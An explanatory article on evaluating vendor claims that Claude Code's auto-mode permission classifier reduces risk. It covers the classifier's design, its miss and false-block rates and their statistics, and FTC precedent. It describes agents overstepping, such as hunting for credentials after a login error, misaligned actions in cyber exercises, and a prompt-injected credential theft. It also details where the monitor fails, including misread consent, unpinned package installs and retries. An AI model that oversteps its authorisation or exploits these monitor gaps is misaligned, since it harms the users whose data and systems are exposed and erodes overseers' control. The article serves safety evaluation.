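# How to judge a vendor's claim that an AI safeguard reduces but does not eliminate risk

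## What the claim says and how the safeguard works

A coding agent is an AI system that carries out software tasks by editing files, running commands and calling outside services. Its commands act on real machines, so a wrong one can delete a database or publish a password. Vendors therefore build in safeguards, which are automated checks meant to stop harmful actions. When they announce a safeguard, they tend to say that it reduces risk but does not eliminate it. The best-documented example is auto mode, a setting in Claude Code, the coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic.

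### The wording in March and in August

Anthropic launched auto mode on 24 March 2026. According to the launch post, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, the mode "reduces risk compared to --dangerously-skip-permissions but doesn't eliminate it entirely". The --dangerously-skip-permissions flag lets the agent act without asking for approval. Anthropic still advised people to use auto mode in isolated environments, such as a virtual machine.

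The sentence had changed by 7 August, when Anthropic published *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The company wrote that auto mode now "reduces risk for most users", but that a system built on classification cannot eliminate risk. It added that people should still review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems users depend on.

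The two sentences sound alike but make different claims, because each compares the safeguard with a different baseline. In March the baseline was an agent with no checks. Even a filter that stops one harmful command a year, and causes no harm of its own, improves on that. In August the baseline was the average user clicking through permission prompts, which is harder to beat because even an inattentive person sometimes denies permission.

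Auto mode still falls well short of a careful reviewer. In *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an Anthropic engineering post of 25 March 2026, John Hughes wrote that whether the measured miss rate (17% on one small set of real cases) is acceptable depends on what auto mode is compared with. He considered it a large improvement for people who had been skipping all checks, but "arguably a regression" for people who approve every action carefully. The August advice about production changes is roughly what remains of that warning.

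"For most users" can also mislead, because it counts people, and harm is not spread evenly among them. Suppose nine in ten developers approve everything by reflex and the tenth reads each command before accepting it. Auto mode could make the nine safer and the tenth less safe, and the August sentence would still be true. But if only the tenth has access to the production database, the company's total risk might have gone up.

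Anthropic's advice about isolation also changed. The September 2026 copy of its documentation page *Choose a permission mode* lists the isolation needed in auto mode as "None", with a sandbox or container as extra protection.

Retellings quickly drop these details. The Decoder's press report on the launch, *Claude Code's new Auto Mode tries to balance safety and speed*, has a passage headed "Risk is reduced, not eliminated" that leaves out what the risk is lower than. In its release notes for the week of 23–27 March, Anthropic made an even bolder claim, that anything destructive or suspicious "gets blocked and surfaced".

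The second half of the claim, that some risk remains, is almost uninformative because, as Anthropic put it in May 2026, any probabilistic defence has a miss rate above zero. A reader needs to know how much risk remains.

### Permission prompts and the four causes of harm

Before auto mode, Claude Code by default asked its user for approval before every file write and every shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system). This is safe if the user reads the prompts, but Anthropic reported in March that users accepted 93% of them. Over time, people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Users could already avoid the prompts in two ways. A sandbox confines the agent to certain files and network addresses, but someone has to configure it for each new capability. Skipping permissions takes no effort but gives no protection. Auto mode is a middle option that hands the approvals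 to a permission classifier, a model that decides whether to allow or block an action before it runs.

Hughes named four reasons why an agent might do something dangerous. The most familiar to Anthropic is overeager behaviour, where the agent is working on the user's problem but goes further than the user would approve. In one case from the company's incident log, an agent hit a login error and began searching configuration files for other credentials. Another reason is an honest mistake, where the agent has the facts wrong. For example, it might treat a shared resource as a disposable test copy and misjudge the blast radius, which is the number of systems, records or people that the action can affect.

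In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file, and the agent that reads them starts working on the attacker's task instead of the user's. The remaining cause is a misaligned model, which pursues a goal of its own. In March Anthropic wrote that it did not currently see this in practice.

That last remark is now slightly out of date. In a later assessment of incidents during cybersecurity exercises, Anthropic called Claude's actions misaligned, though within a narrow scope and unlikely to recur in ordinary use. The company says the models never strayed from the exercises they had been given and in some cases tried to stop the task. By the March definitions, that behaviour looks closer to overeagerness than to a private goal, though the boundary between the categories is evidently not sharp.

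The cause of an unsafe action matters a good deal when measuring the safeguard, though less when blocking the action, since the remedy is the same whatever the cause. Anthropic tuned the classifier to overeager behaviour and honest mistakes because it had examples of those from internal testing. A good result on one cause does not automatically carry over to the others.

### How auto mode worked at launch

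Suppose a user asks the agent to tidy up a project and its old branches (parallel versions of the code). The agent first reads some files. Reading changes nothing, so it is on a fixed list of safe tools and runs at once. The agent then rewrites a script inside the project folder, which also runs without a classifier call, on the reasoning that version control keeps the earlier text and a person can review the edit afterwards.

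Next the agent issues a shell command to delete branches on the team's shared server, and the classifier checks it. In the March design, the classifier checked every action that the first two steps had not already allowed: shell commands, web requests, calls to external tools, launches of subordinate agents, and file operations outside the project. Users could also write rules to pre-approve particular commands. Auto mode kept narrow rules but suspended broad ones, such as a rule allowing any Python program, because they would have let the most damaging commands bypass the classifier.

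The classifier works in two stages. First, a fast filter, instructed to err towards blocking, gives a yes-or-no answer. If it clears the action, the action runs. If it flags the action, the same model processes the same input again, this time reasoning step by step, and either confirms or lifts the block.

This arrangement saves money because most actions never need the slow stage. The slow stage reduces false alarms by releasing some of the actions the filter flagged, but it can release dangerous ones by mistake, and it can never catch one that the filter cleared. If the filter clears a share *a* of dangerous actions, and the slow stage releases a share *b* of the dangerous actions that were flagged, the whole pipeline misses *a* + (1 − *a*)*b* of dangerous actions, which is never less than *a*.

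The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, which are the actual commands. It does not receive the agent's own prose or the results that tools return. Anthropic removed the prose so that an agent could not argue the classifier into a bad decision ("this is safe because the user implicitly approved it"). It removed the results because hostile text usually arrives through them. These removals leave the classifier with less context. For example, if the agent tries to cancel a job whose number the user never mentioned, the classifier cannot tell whether the agent got the number from a database query or made it up.

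Anthropic tried other combinations of inputs. The classifier performed worse on Anthropic's set of overeager actions when the input included prose and results. It missed the fewest dangerous actions when given only tool calls, but it also blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

The rules are written instructions. At launch they listed more than twenty grounds for blocking, including destroying data or sending it outside, weakening security settings, running untrusted code, and bypassing review on shared systems. A short list of exceptions followed, then a test of what the user had authorised. By default the classifier trusted only the code repository in which the agent was working. It was instructed to judge a command by what it does, not by how it reads, so a harmful script is still harmful if the agent saves it to a file first. Anything the agent chose by itself counted as unauthorised.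 "Clean up my branches" did not cover a mass deletion, so the classifier should block the command in the example.

When the safeguard blocks an action, the session continues, and the agent receives a reason for the refusal and an instruction to look for a safer route. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in one session, the system stops the agent and escalates to a person. In unattended runs, it ends the process instead.

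A separate probe scans incoming tool results for signs of prompt injection. It adds a warning to what the agent reads but blocks nothing.

Many actions therefore either fall outside the classifier's reach or are allowed by default. In *Auto mode for Claude Code*, published on launch day, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) pointed out that the default exceptions let an agent install any software package that the project already lists. If the list doesn't fix version numbers and someone has tampered with the newest release, the agent installs the tampered release and no rule blocks it. Willison cited an attack on the package LiteLLM from that same morning. He also objected more broadly that AI-based checks are non-deterministic, and said he would prefer a sandbox with fixed limits on files and network access. The package example is hard to answer even if one doesn't share that preference,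 because a test set made up of actions classed as dangerous under the rules would not contain it, and so would never count it as a miss.

### What Anthropic has changed since

Anthropic's documentation as of November 2026 describes the same basic design, though much of the detail has changed. Reads still need no classifier check, nor do edits in the working folder. A classifier still checks most other actions, and the thresholds are still three and twenty blocks.

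The classifier model was Claude Sonnet 4.6 in March and is now Sonnet 5 by default. In many sessions, Anthropic's servers check actions as part of the main model's requests, and Claude Code refuses to run an action if the server returns no verdict on it. When Claude Code sends its own classifier requests, it now includes CLAUDE.md, a file of standing instructions for the project. For commands that would discard unsaved work, the classifier also receives information on whether any exists. Edits to certain sensitive files, such as those that run whenever a shell starts, are no longer allowed automatically.

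Some rules have become stricter. The list of blocked actions has grown to more than forty entries, including changing internet address records, switching production features, and merging code that no human has approved. In its configuration guide, Anthropic describes a class of hard denials that users cannot lift even with an explicit request; the built-in one covers sending data outside. Users can clear any other block by naming the exact action.

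Other default rules have loosened. The ones Willison quoted in March blocked any push straight to a repository's main branch, because it bypasses review. Version 2.1.203 lifted that block for routine pushes, and since version 2.1.211 the agent may by default push to almost any branch of the repository. The classifier still checks the content, and the server's branch protection still applies. If a team deploys automatically from its main branch, a push to that branch changes the production system.

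Unattended runs also end differently. When the number of blocks exceeds the threshold, the action does not run, but the agent continues working. It may find a harmless alternative, or it may make further attempts throughout the night, each of which the classifier has to catch.

Even documents written two months apart can disagree. In September, the classifier decided whether to allow commands that would delete a home directory or the whole file system. By November, such commands, once recognised, skipped the classifier by default. In a terminal, the user now gets a prompt with a two-minute countdown, and the command is refused if they don't respond in time.

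In the same period, auto mode went from a preview for one group of customers to the default for terminal sessions on every plan. The accompanying warning that the mode "does not guarantee safety" and does not replace review of sensitive operations is blunter than either announcement.

### Miss rate, false-block rate and what remains

A safeguard of this kind has two error rates. The miss rate (or false-negative rate) is the share of dangerous actions it lets through, and the false-block rate (or false-positive rate) is the share of harmless actions it blocks. The table uses invented counts for 10,000 actions, of which 100 are dangerous.

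| Who or what decides | Dangerous actions let through (of 100) | Harmless actions blocked (of 9,900) |
| :--- | ---: | ---: |
| Nobody | 100 | 0 |
| A person clicking by habit | 90 | 20 |
| The safeguard | 15 | 99 |
| A careful reviewer | 5 | 10 |

The safeguard's miss rate here is 15 in 100, or 15%, and its false-block rate is 99 in 9,900, or 1%. How much it reduces risk depends on what it is compared with. It lets through 85% fewer dangerous actions than no checks would, and about 83% fewer than habitual clicking, but three times as many as a careful reviewer.

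A vendor could also truthfully write that 99.8% of the actions its safeguard allows are harmless, but the figure would be 99% with no safeguard. Dangerous actions are rare, so any percentage taken over all actions will look good.

Residual risk is the risk that remains with the safeguard in place. It depends on how many dangerous actions the safeguard misses, here 15, and on how bad each one is. Deleting one customer database is worse than deleting fifteen scratch files. Residual risk also depends on exposure, the number of sessions or actions in which harm could occur. If the team comes to trust the safeguard and gives its agents seven times as much of the same work, 105 dangerous actions get through, more than the 100 that got through with no checks at the old volume.

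A miss rate applies to each attempt, so retries also raise the chance that a dangerous action gets through. If attempts succeeded or failed independently, at least one of five would get through about 56% of the time at a 15% miss rate. Real retries resemble one another, so the true figure is probably lower, but measuring it would require a test that allows retries.

### Questions to put to the claim

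The claim that a safeguard "reduces risk" is incomplete unless the evidence shows what the risk was compared with, and for which actions and users it fell. A team should look for a baseline that matches its own habits, which may differ from those of the vendor's average user. A figure for stolen data may not hold for careless deletions, and no figure for the classifier covers actions that never reach it. An average across all users can hide the results for the few people whose agents can access production.

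A reader judging the claim needs to know which version was tested. One of the outside tests that Anthropic cited in August used version 2.1.205 of Claude Code, which came before the wider permission to push code. The reader also needs to know who measured the reduction, whether the developer could tune the safeguard against the test, and how much risk remains, both in the number of harmful actions and in what each could destroy.

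## What the vendor's documents and the law commit it to

A buyer can answer some of these questions from Anthropic's own documents. Some statements in them are commitments that Anthropic can keep or break, while others describe how the software currently behaves. The contract also limits what Anthropic owes when something goes wrong. A buyer who reads every statement as an assurance will think Anthropic has promised much more than it has.

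### One safeguard in six documents

The firmest commitments in the August release post concern price and notice. Anthropic wrote that it had stopped charging Claude Code users on its Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans for the classifier's tokens (the units of text it bills by). It said it would not change any default that a user had pinned and would notify Enterprise administrators before changing theirs. It also planned to make auto mode the default for Enterprise, API and cloud-platform customers "in the coming month", and to stop charging them for the classifier's tokens.

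Public documents show that the change to the starting mode came slightly later than scheduled. On 23 September, Anthropic's documentation still listed Manual, the mode with permission prompts, as the starting mode for Enterprise plans and API keys. *Claude Code CLI*, an independent guide updated on 14 October, reports that the change had taken effect by then. It adds that Enterprise and API customers pay nothing for checks that run on Anthropic's servers, but do pay when Claude Code falls back on a local check.

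Anthropic gave no comparable undertaking about misses. It wrote that the classifier is "designed to never approve" sending code or secrets outside. That describes a design aim, so if a secret leaks anyway, the company has missed the aim, but it is hard to say that it has broken a promise. Anthropic also reports in the post that auto mode "matched or outperformed manual review" on every measure tested. It has to be able to support that claim, but the claim concerns past tests and does not commit the company to any result in a customer's next session.

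The March engineering post is the most candid of the documents. In it, Anthropic's John Hughes called the 17% miss rate "the honest number" and wrote that auto mode is "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review" on high-stakes infrastructure. He also conceded that the list of over-broad user rules that auto mode suspends will inevitably be incomplete. These admissions are useful, but they describe the system as it stood in March and don't oblige Anthropic to keep the miss rate at 17% or lower it.

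For the model's behaviour without the safeguard, Hughes referred readers to the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which is the report on the model's testing that Anthropic published with it. Anthropic launched the model on 5 February, according to its *Release notes*, about seven weeks before auto mode existed. The system card can help a buyer judge how readily the model oversteps, but it cannot show how often the classifier stops it from doing so.

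In its product documentation, Anthropic uses the word "guarantee" for deny rules, which are fixed settings that block a named command in every mode without using a classifier. It gives no guarantee for auto mode itself. If a user tells the agent "don't push", auto mode's classifier treats that as a reason to block, but the instruction can be lost when Claude Code condenses a long conversation to save space. Anthropic advises adding a deny rule "for a hard guarantee".

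Descriptions also go out of date quickly. In September, the documentation stated that a user's "ask" rules, which require a prompt before particular commands, still applied in auto mode. On 9 November, Anthropic exempted tool calls made by mods, which are pieces of code that run inside Claude Code, from these rules, although deny rules and the organisation's policy still apply to them. Three days earlier, it had tightened the handling of actions that the server cannot check because a customer has turned off telemetry or feature flags. These actions now go to the user or are refused, and Claude Code no longer falls back on its built-in classifier.

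*Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (Soldani, 2026) counts 63 notes about release-specific behaviour in the documentation pages it cites, over roughly 160 releases. Soldani checked the book against those pages line by line, but still cautions that documentation describes intended behaviour and that a running installation can differ. The same is true of the deny rule, so a team that depends on one should try the forbidden command on a test machine and see whether Claude Code refuses it.

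The terms of service set out who pays when a safeguard fails to prevent damage. In the versions in force in 2025, Anthropic supplied its services "as is", disclaimed warranties as far as the law allowed and capped its liability. The cap was the greater of $100 and six months' payments for consumers, and the previous twelve months' fees for commercial customers. Under such a cap, a company that pays $3,000 a year and loses $200,000 when its agent deletes a database could recover at most $3,000, and it would first have to show that Anthropic was liable.

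Clauses like these are ordinary in software contracts. They matter more here because Anthropic's announcements encourage customers to let its classifier make a decision their own staff would otherwise make, while the customer still bears most of the loss from a bad decision. The software does little to make this clear. Anthropic shows a dialog asking users to accept responsibility for what the agent does when they first start a session with all checks off, but when the default first puts them into auto mode, they see a notice with a link to the documentation. A user could easily infer that Anthropic has taken on the responsibility along with the approvals, which the contract does not support.

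### The default has spread further than the data

Auto mode spread first as an option and then as the default. Anthropic's *Week 21 · May 18–22, 2026* (2026) announced its arrival on the Pro plan, and a growing share of customers has since had to opt out if they don't want it.

| Date in 2026 | Who could use it, or got it by default | Source |
| :--- | :--- | :--- |
| 24 March | Team plan, as an optional research preview | Anthropic, launch post |
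| 18–22 May | Pro plan, optional | Anthropic, weekly notes |
| 1–5 June | Amazon Bedrock, Google Vertex and Microsoft Foundry, after setting a variable | Anthropic, weekly notes |
| 10 July | All Claude Code users, optional | Anthropic, update to the launch post |
| 14 August | Default for new Claude Code sessions on Pro, Max and Team | Anthropic, release post |
| By 14 October | Default for interactive terminal and VS Code sessions on every plan and provider | *Claude Code CLI* |
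| Last week of October | Default for new sessions in most Claude apps on Pro, Max and Team | Anthropic, update of 22 October |

The last row is about auto mode outside Claude Code. In the update of 22 October, Anthropic told app users that "safe actions go ahead, and risky ones are blocked". Later in the update, it said that the data in the article are "specifically for Claude Code". Anthropic deserves credit for saying so, but this leaves its unqualified claim about the apps without published figures.

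The coding results may not carry over to other work, because much of auto mode's design relies on features of programming. For example, edits inside a project skip the classifier because version control keeps the earlier text. A sent email can't be restored to an earlier version, and Anthropic announced that Claude has been able to send email and change calendars and shared files through its Microsoft 365 connector since July. For browser tasks, the outside evaluators Anthropic commissioned used their own integration and did not test the safeguards in Anthropic's Chrome extension.

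Automatic approval is nonetheless the default when people use that extension from the side panel of Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work. In its guide to the extension, Anthropic writes that Claude reviews each action, "automatically blocking anything it determines to be unsafe". That sentence is almost impossible to prove false, because if a dangerous action gets through, Claude did not determine it to be unsafe. "Risky ones are blocked" is a claim about the actions themselves rather than Claude's judgment of them, so a single risky action that gets through contradicts it.

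Anthropic's March release notes have the same problem. They describe the feature as blocking anything destructive or suspicious, but that week's engineering post reported misses. Somebody probably left out the exception while summarizing the feature in two sentences, but a developer who read only the notes still got a false picture.

A number can be accurate and still not support the claim a vendor bases on it. Anthropic reported that about 10% of sessions at the payroll company Gusto have included a classifier denial since mid-May, and called this "evidence it's doing real work without slowing legitimate tasks". But the figure would still be 10% if every one of those denials had stopped a harmless command. To check the claim, someone would have to review the blocked actions and sort the dangerous from the harmless.

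Customers need some effort to follow all this. Anthropic's general release notes for its apps and plans have no entry, up to 6 November, for auto mode becoming the default anywhere. The news is in blog posts, in updates added to the top of older posts, and in the notes for Claude Code.

The baseline can also shift as the default spreads. On 4 November, Anthropic changed the command that helps customers set up their own agents, so that a new agent's built-in tools get a policy labelled "Judge risky actions". The other option is to let them run without asking. The default almost certainly reduces risk for a customer who would have chosen that option, but it could raise or lower risk for an app user who had been approving each email before it was sent.

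### How other vendors word it

The closest counterpart to auto mode is Auto-review, a permission mode in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Anthropic used it as the comparison in its August post but noted in a footnote that OpenAI had released a new version the week before, which could change the results. A failure rate that a vendor publishes for a rival's product can therefore be out of date when it appears.

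OpenAI's 2025 documentation for Codex presented a sandbox as the main safeguard. By default, the agent could write only inside its workspace and had no network access. OpenAI warned that turning on internet access exposed users to prompt injection and to the theft of code or secrets. A customer can test the sandbox's limits by trying to get past them, without having to estimate how well a model judges intent.

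GitHub similarly told users that year not to treat the firewall around its Copilot coding agent as a comprehensive security solution. It specified that the firewall covered processes the agent started through its command-line tool but not some others, such as the servers that connect the agent to outside services. This is more useful than a general remark that risk remains, because a reader can see which processes to lock down by other means.

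Cursor makes a code editor with a built-in agent. In 2025 the company wrote that its list of commands that could run without approval was a best-effort convenience, and that it did not regard the list as a security control. A vendor that says this has made hardly any safety claim, so there is little to hold it to.

All of this wording dates from 2025, and the three companies often revise their pages, so a buyer should read the current version. Anthropic appears more forthcoming than these warnings because it published a miss rate, which customers can use in their own calculations. It also appears more open to challenge because it claimed that its safeguard works better than human approval, and that claim needs evidence.

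### The rule that evidence comes first

In the United States, section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive business practices. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces it, explained in a 1984 policy statement that a company must have a reasonable basis for an objective claim before making it. A claim is objective if evidence could show it to be true or false. "Auto mode reduces risk for most users" is objective even though it contains no number, while "Auto mode is a pleasure to use" is not.

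If a company mentions a particular kind of proof for a claim, it must have at least that much. In the line under its August headline, Anthropic said that auto mode caught more dangerous commands than manual review "in our testing", so it must have tests that show this. Where a company mentions no proof, the FTC decides how much evidence it needs by considering the kind of product and claim, the harm a false claim would do, the good a true one would do, the cost of testing, and what experts in the field would expect. A false claim about a safeguard that protects production data could do a lot of harm, and an AI developer can test a classifier fairly cheaply. Both are reasons to require proper tests.

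A company must have a basis for its claim before announcing it, so a study finished afterward does not meet this requirement, even if it supports the claim. The FTC need not prove that anyone meant to deceive, and it considers what a reasonable customer would understand the wording to state or imply.

The rule concerns the evidence a company holds, though, and the company doesn't have to publish it. So the lack of published data for the Claude apps does not show that Anthropic broke the law in October. Anthropic wrote that it had used its Claude Code findings to strengthen auto mode across all its products, and it may have tested the apps separately without saying so.

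A competitor can also sue over a false comparison under the Lanham Act, a separate federal statute. If the advertiser cites tests, the competitor can win by showing that the tests do not establish what the advertiser says they do. Anthropic's August post names OpenAI's product and reports a failure rate for it, so Anthropic had a legal reason to run and describe that comparison carefully.

### Cases about detection and accuracy

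The case closest to the October extension is the FTC's 2025 action against Workado, which advertised 98% accuracy for a tool for telling whether a person or an AI had written a text. The FTC alleged that the model had been trained or fine-tuned only for academic writing, while Workado marketed the tool for text of all kinds. In independent testing on general-purpose text, it was 53% accurate, barely better than chance. Workado paid no fine, but under the final order of August 2025 it may not make such claims without competent and reliable evidence, and it had to write to customers about the settlement.

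Nobody has shown that auto mode's performance falls like that outside Claude Code. But Workado's claim could fail even if its 98% figure was a real test result. A score on one kind of material is weak evidence of performance on another, and the only way to find out how weak is to test on the second kind.

Evolv Technologies, which sold AI-based scanners to schools and stadiums, made a much bolder claim. According to the FTC's complaint of November 2024, it advertised that the scanners would detect all weapons and ignore harmless belongings. The FTC alleged that they had missed weapons in schools, including a seven-inch knife that a student then used in a stabbing, and had raised alarms over ordinary school items. In the settlement, Evolv accepted a ban on unsupported claims about detection and false alarms, and it had to let certain schools cancel their contracts. The case concerned both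 kinds of detector error, missed weapons and false alarms, as well as Evolv's comparison of its scanners with ordinary metal detectors.

State law can also apply to this sort of claim. Pieces Technologies sold hospitals a system that summarises patients' records, and it advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 in 100,000. A hallucination is a statement that the AI made up. In September 2024, the Texas attorney general alleged that the company's metrics were probably inaccurate and had misled hospitals. Pieces denied any wrongdoing and settled without paying a penalty. It agreed to explain what any such metrics mean and how it calculates them. It is sensible to ask for this explanation with any very small error rate, because the result depends largely on which errors the vendor counts as "severe".

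The company accessiBe advertised that its AI tool could make any website meet the standard guidelines for accessibility to disabled people. The FTC alleged that the tool often failed to do so and that the company had presented paid reviews as independent. In January 2025, accessiBe agreed to pay $1 million.

These cases all ended in settlements, so no court tried the allegations, and they show what regulators will pursue more than what the law requires. Political priorities also shift. In December 2025 the FTC set aside its 2024 order against Rytr, an AI writing service it had accused of helping users produce fake reviews. But that order concerned what customers might do with a tool, and the FTC had finalized its action against Workado over a false accuracy figure only four months earlier, under the same chairman.

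### Whether the caveat cures the claim

A vendor that says its safeguard "reduces risk but does not eliminate it" still needs evidence that the safeguard reduces risk. The caveat only makes clear that the safeguard doesn't catch everything. If the vendor has run no tests, the caveat is still true, but "reduces risk" is an objective claim without a basis. If Evolv had advertised that its scanners found most weapons, though not all, the FTC would have had a harder time arguing that Evolv claimed to find every weapon, but Evolv would still have needed evidence that they found most.

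Some of Anthropic's wording legitimately narrows its claims. In March, it wrote that auto mode reduces risk compared with skipping permissions, and the comparison limited what it had to prove. It also said the classifier may let a risky action through when the user's intent is ambiguous or when Claude has too little information about the customer's systems. A team can address these conditions by giving precise instructions and specifying for the classifier which servers matter. The August caveat names no such conditions, and it would be just as true of a classifier that missed 90% of dangerous actions.

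Anthropic has a good reply to part of this. No classifier can promise zero misses, so a vendor can only admit them or hide them. If regulators and customers treated every admission as a confession of wrongdoing, vendors would publish less, and buyers would be worse off. Anthropic highlighted its worst figure in March. In August, it reported a lower miss rate from an outside test and warned readers not to take it as the rate on real traffic, a kind of caveat few advertisers volunteer.

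The law requires a vendor to have a reasonable basis for the reduction it claims, not to show zero misses. Anthropic has published tests that address its claim about Claude Code, though they have weaknesses. Its position is weakest on the apps, where it made its broadest claim and published nothing to support it. An Enterprise administrator who gets the promised email about the new default could reasonably ask which actions Anthropic tested in the apps, how many dangerous ones got through, and what it compared that number with.

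## The vendor's own tests on labelled actions

The simplest evidence a vendor can offer for a safeguard is a scored test. The vendor's staff collect actions that agents have taken or might take, label each one dangerous or harmless, and run the classifier on them. They then count the dangerous actions it misses and the harmless ones it flags. This takes little effort because nobody has to carry out the actions, but the result depends on which actions are included and who labels them.

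Anthropic published a test of this kind, using three sets of actions, in its March 2026 engineering post. The first set held 10,000 real tool calls from Claude Code sessions run by Anthropic employees. The second held 52 real actions in which the agent went beyond what its user wanted. The third held 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data to outside destinations, such as posting sensitive data to a web address, pushing code to an untrusted server or putting a password inside a link. Many of these attempts were disguised.

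| Test set | Error counted | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
| :--- | :--- | ---: | ---: |
| 10,000 real tool calls | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Dangerous actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic data thefts | Dangerous actions missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The last column describes the system customers got. The tests include no separate set for honest mistakes, although Anthropic tuned the classifier for them, and none for prompt injection.

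Anthropic doesn't explain how it established that the 10,000 calls behind the 0.4% false-block rate were harmless, or whether they include file reads and project edits, which never reach the classifier. If half of the calls skipped the classifier, the false-block rate for the rest would be 0.8%.

### What the second stage gains and costs

On the 10,000 real calls, the fast filter flagged about 850 and the slow stage released about 810 of them, leaving 40 false blocks. Few people would tolerate the fast filter alone, because a session with 200 checked actions would have about 17 false blocks, close to the limit of 20 at which Claude Code stopped the agent.

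The drawback appears in the other two rows. If the filter cleared 6.6% of the overeager actions and the whole pipeline missed 17%, the slow stage must have released about 11% of those the filter had flagged. For the synthetic thefts, the same calculation gives about 4%.

The slow stage therefore separates harmless actions from dangerous ones fairly well, releasing 95% of the harmless actions it sees and a much smaller share of the dangerous ones. But Anthropic writes that it "lets a few more dangerous actions through", which understates the increase. Misses rose from about 18 to 57 on the synthetic set and more than doubled on the real one. A team guarding a production database might accept more false blocks in exchange for fewer misses, but the published rates reflect the balance Anthropic chose for its default product.

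### How much 52 cases can show

Nine misses in 52 cases would be 17.3%, so the 17% presumably means nine. A different 52 cases might have produced six misses or thirteen. The Wilson interval, a standard method that works reasonably well for small samples, shows how far the true rate could plausibly lie from the measured one:

$$\frac{\hat p+\frac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}$$

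Here p̂ is the measured rate (9/52), *n* is the number of cases (52), and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The result is 0.196 ± 0.102, or about 9% to 30%. The test is therefore compatible with a classifier that misses anywhere from one in eleven dangerous actions to three in ten.

The same formula gives an interval of 4.4% to 7.3% for the synthetic thefts and 0.3% to 0.5% for the false blocks. So Anthropic measured the rate of false blocks very precisely, but the rate of missed overeager actions only roughly. This is understandable, because a case enters the real set only if Claude attempts something dangerous in a real session and somebody captures and labels it. Narrowing the interval for overeager actions to about three points either side of 17% would take some 600 cases.

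No whole number of misses in 52 cases gives the filter's 6.6%. Three misses would be 5.8% and four would be 7.7%. Anthropic does not explain the figure. It may be an average over several runs, since a model can give different answers to the same input. If the 17% is also an average, "nine of 52" is only approximate, but the interval would hardly shrink, because repeated runs of the same 52 cases add no new cases.

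People often leave out the sample size when they repeat the number. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, published in May, states that auto mode "catches roughly 83% of overeager behaviors before they execute" but does not mention that the sample size was 52. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent study of auto mode, describes both the 0.4% and the 17% as rates "on production traffic". This description is roughly right for the 0.4%, which came from employees' ordinary work, but the 17% came from a small set that Anthropic's staff had picked out.

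### Where the cases came from

The interval accounts only for random sampling error, and it treats the 52 cases as a random sample of all the dangerous actions Claude attempts. Anthropic took them from sessions in which an employee had denied the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so the set includes only actions that a person noticed. If an agent switched off a log and nobody found out, that action is not in the set.

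Unnoticed actions are probably harder for the classifier to catch too, because whatever made them look ordinary to a developer could do the same for a model. This would put the true miss rate above 17%. The true rate could instead be lower if employees mostly recorded the difficult, arguable cases and left out the blatant ones. The first effect seems more likely to be the larger one, but the post gives no way to measure either.

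Anthropic also tuned the fast filter on the 52 cases and used its overeagerness set to choose what the classifier gets to read, so this was not a held-out test, which uses cases the developer has never seen. A developer who adjusts a system against so few examples can easily fit it to their quirks without meaning to, and the system will then do worse on new ones. The rate was still 17% after this tuning, which suggests the problem is hard.

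The choice of cases can greatly change the result. *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, besthub.dev's summary of the independent study, reports a miss rate of 81% on deliberately ambiguous requests.

The definition of "overeager" also excludes some harm. In a February 2026 exercise that Anthropic describes, a researcher tricked an employee into pasting a prompt into Claude Code that included, among routine setup steps, a request to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude completed the theft in 24 of 25 attempts. The exercise took place before auto mode's release and did not test it. But because the user had entered the request, a set of actions that exceed the user's request would not include this theft. Anthropic concluded that defences based on the user's intent would detect nothing unusual in such a case, and that only limits on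 file and network access would work.

The figures are also getting old. In March, Anthropic said it would keep expanding the set of real overeager actions. In its August release post, it lists several improvements to the classifier, including a check on whether code is being pushed to a public or private destination, and reports other tests, but gives no new score on this set. The 17% therefore applies to the March classifier, which ran on an older model than the current default, and the rate today could be better or worse.

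### Why it misses actions it recognises as dangerous

In most of the misses that Anthropic's staff examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger, such as a deletion or a change to infrastructure, but wrongly treated the user as having consented to the action.

For example, a user says "Clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed set of code changes), and the agent tries to force-push, which overwrites the shared history of the code. The classifier recognises the force-push as dangerous but allows it because the user's request seems to cover it. In other cases, the user has approved a similar action earlier, and the classifier treats that one approval as standing permission.

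This may also explain why the slow stage adds so many misses. A model that reasons at length has more chances to find something in the conversation that looks like permission. Anthropic does not make this connection, and the evidence for it is thin, since "the majority" of nine misses could be as few as five.

Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions to fix the problem, but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. The problem seems hard to fix because a classifier that requires users to name every risky step will block things they plainly asked for, while one that accepts loose wording will sometimes authorise a force-push that nobody wanted. Precise instructions from users help, but users have to give them before they know which dangerous step the agent will attempt.

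### A miss rate is not a risk per session

A 17% miss rate applies only when the agent attempts something dangerous, and most actions are harmless, so it is not the share of sessions that end in harm. To estimate that share, a team also needs to know how often its agents make such attempts.

Suppose a session contains 200 actions that reach the classifier, and one in 10,000 such actions is dangerous. With a 17% miss rate, the expected number of misses per session is 200 × 0.0001 × 0.17 = 0.0034, or about one miss in every 300 sessions. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, the same miss rate leads to about one miss in every 30 sessions. Both frequencies of dangerous actions are invented, because Anthropic's March post doesn't include a real one. Readers can't estimate it from the 52 cases either, because the post doesn't include the number of sessions Anthropic's staff searched to find them.

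False blocks, by contrast, can happen on nearly every action. At a rate of 0.4% per action, a session with 200 checked actions has about a 55% chance of at least one false block, if the errors are independent. Anthropic says a false block usually leads to only a single retry.

At these two rates, if one action in 10,000 is dangerous, the classifier would make about 40 false blocks for every 0.83 correct ones, so roughly 48 in 49 blocks would be mistakes. A developer who sees that many false alarms could start overriding them by reflex, which is how permission prompts failed.

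### What OpenAI and Cursor have published

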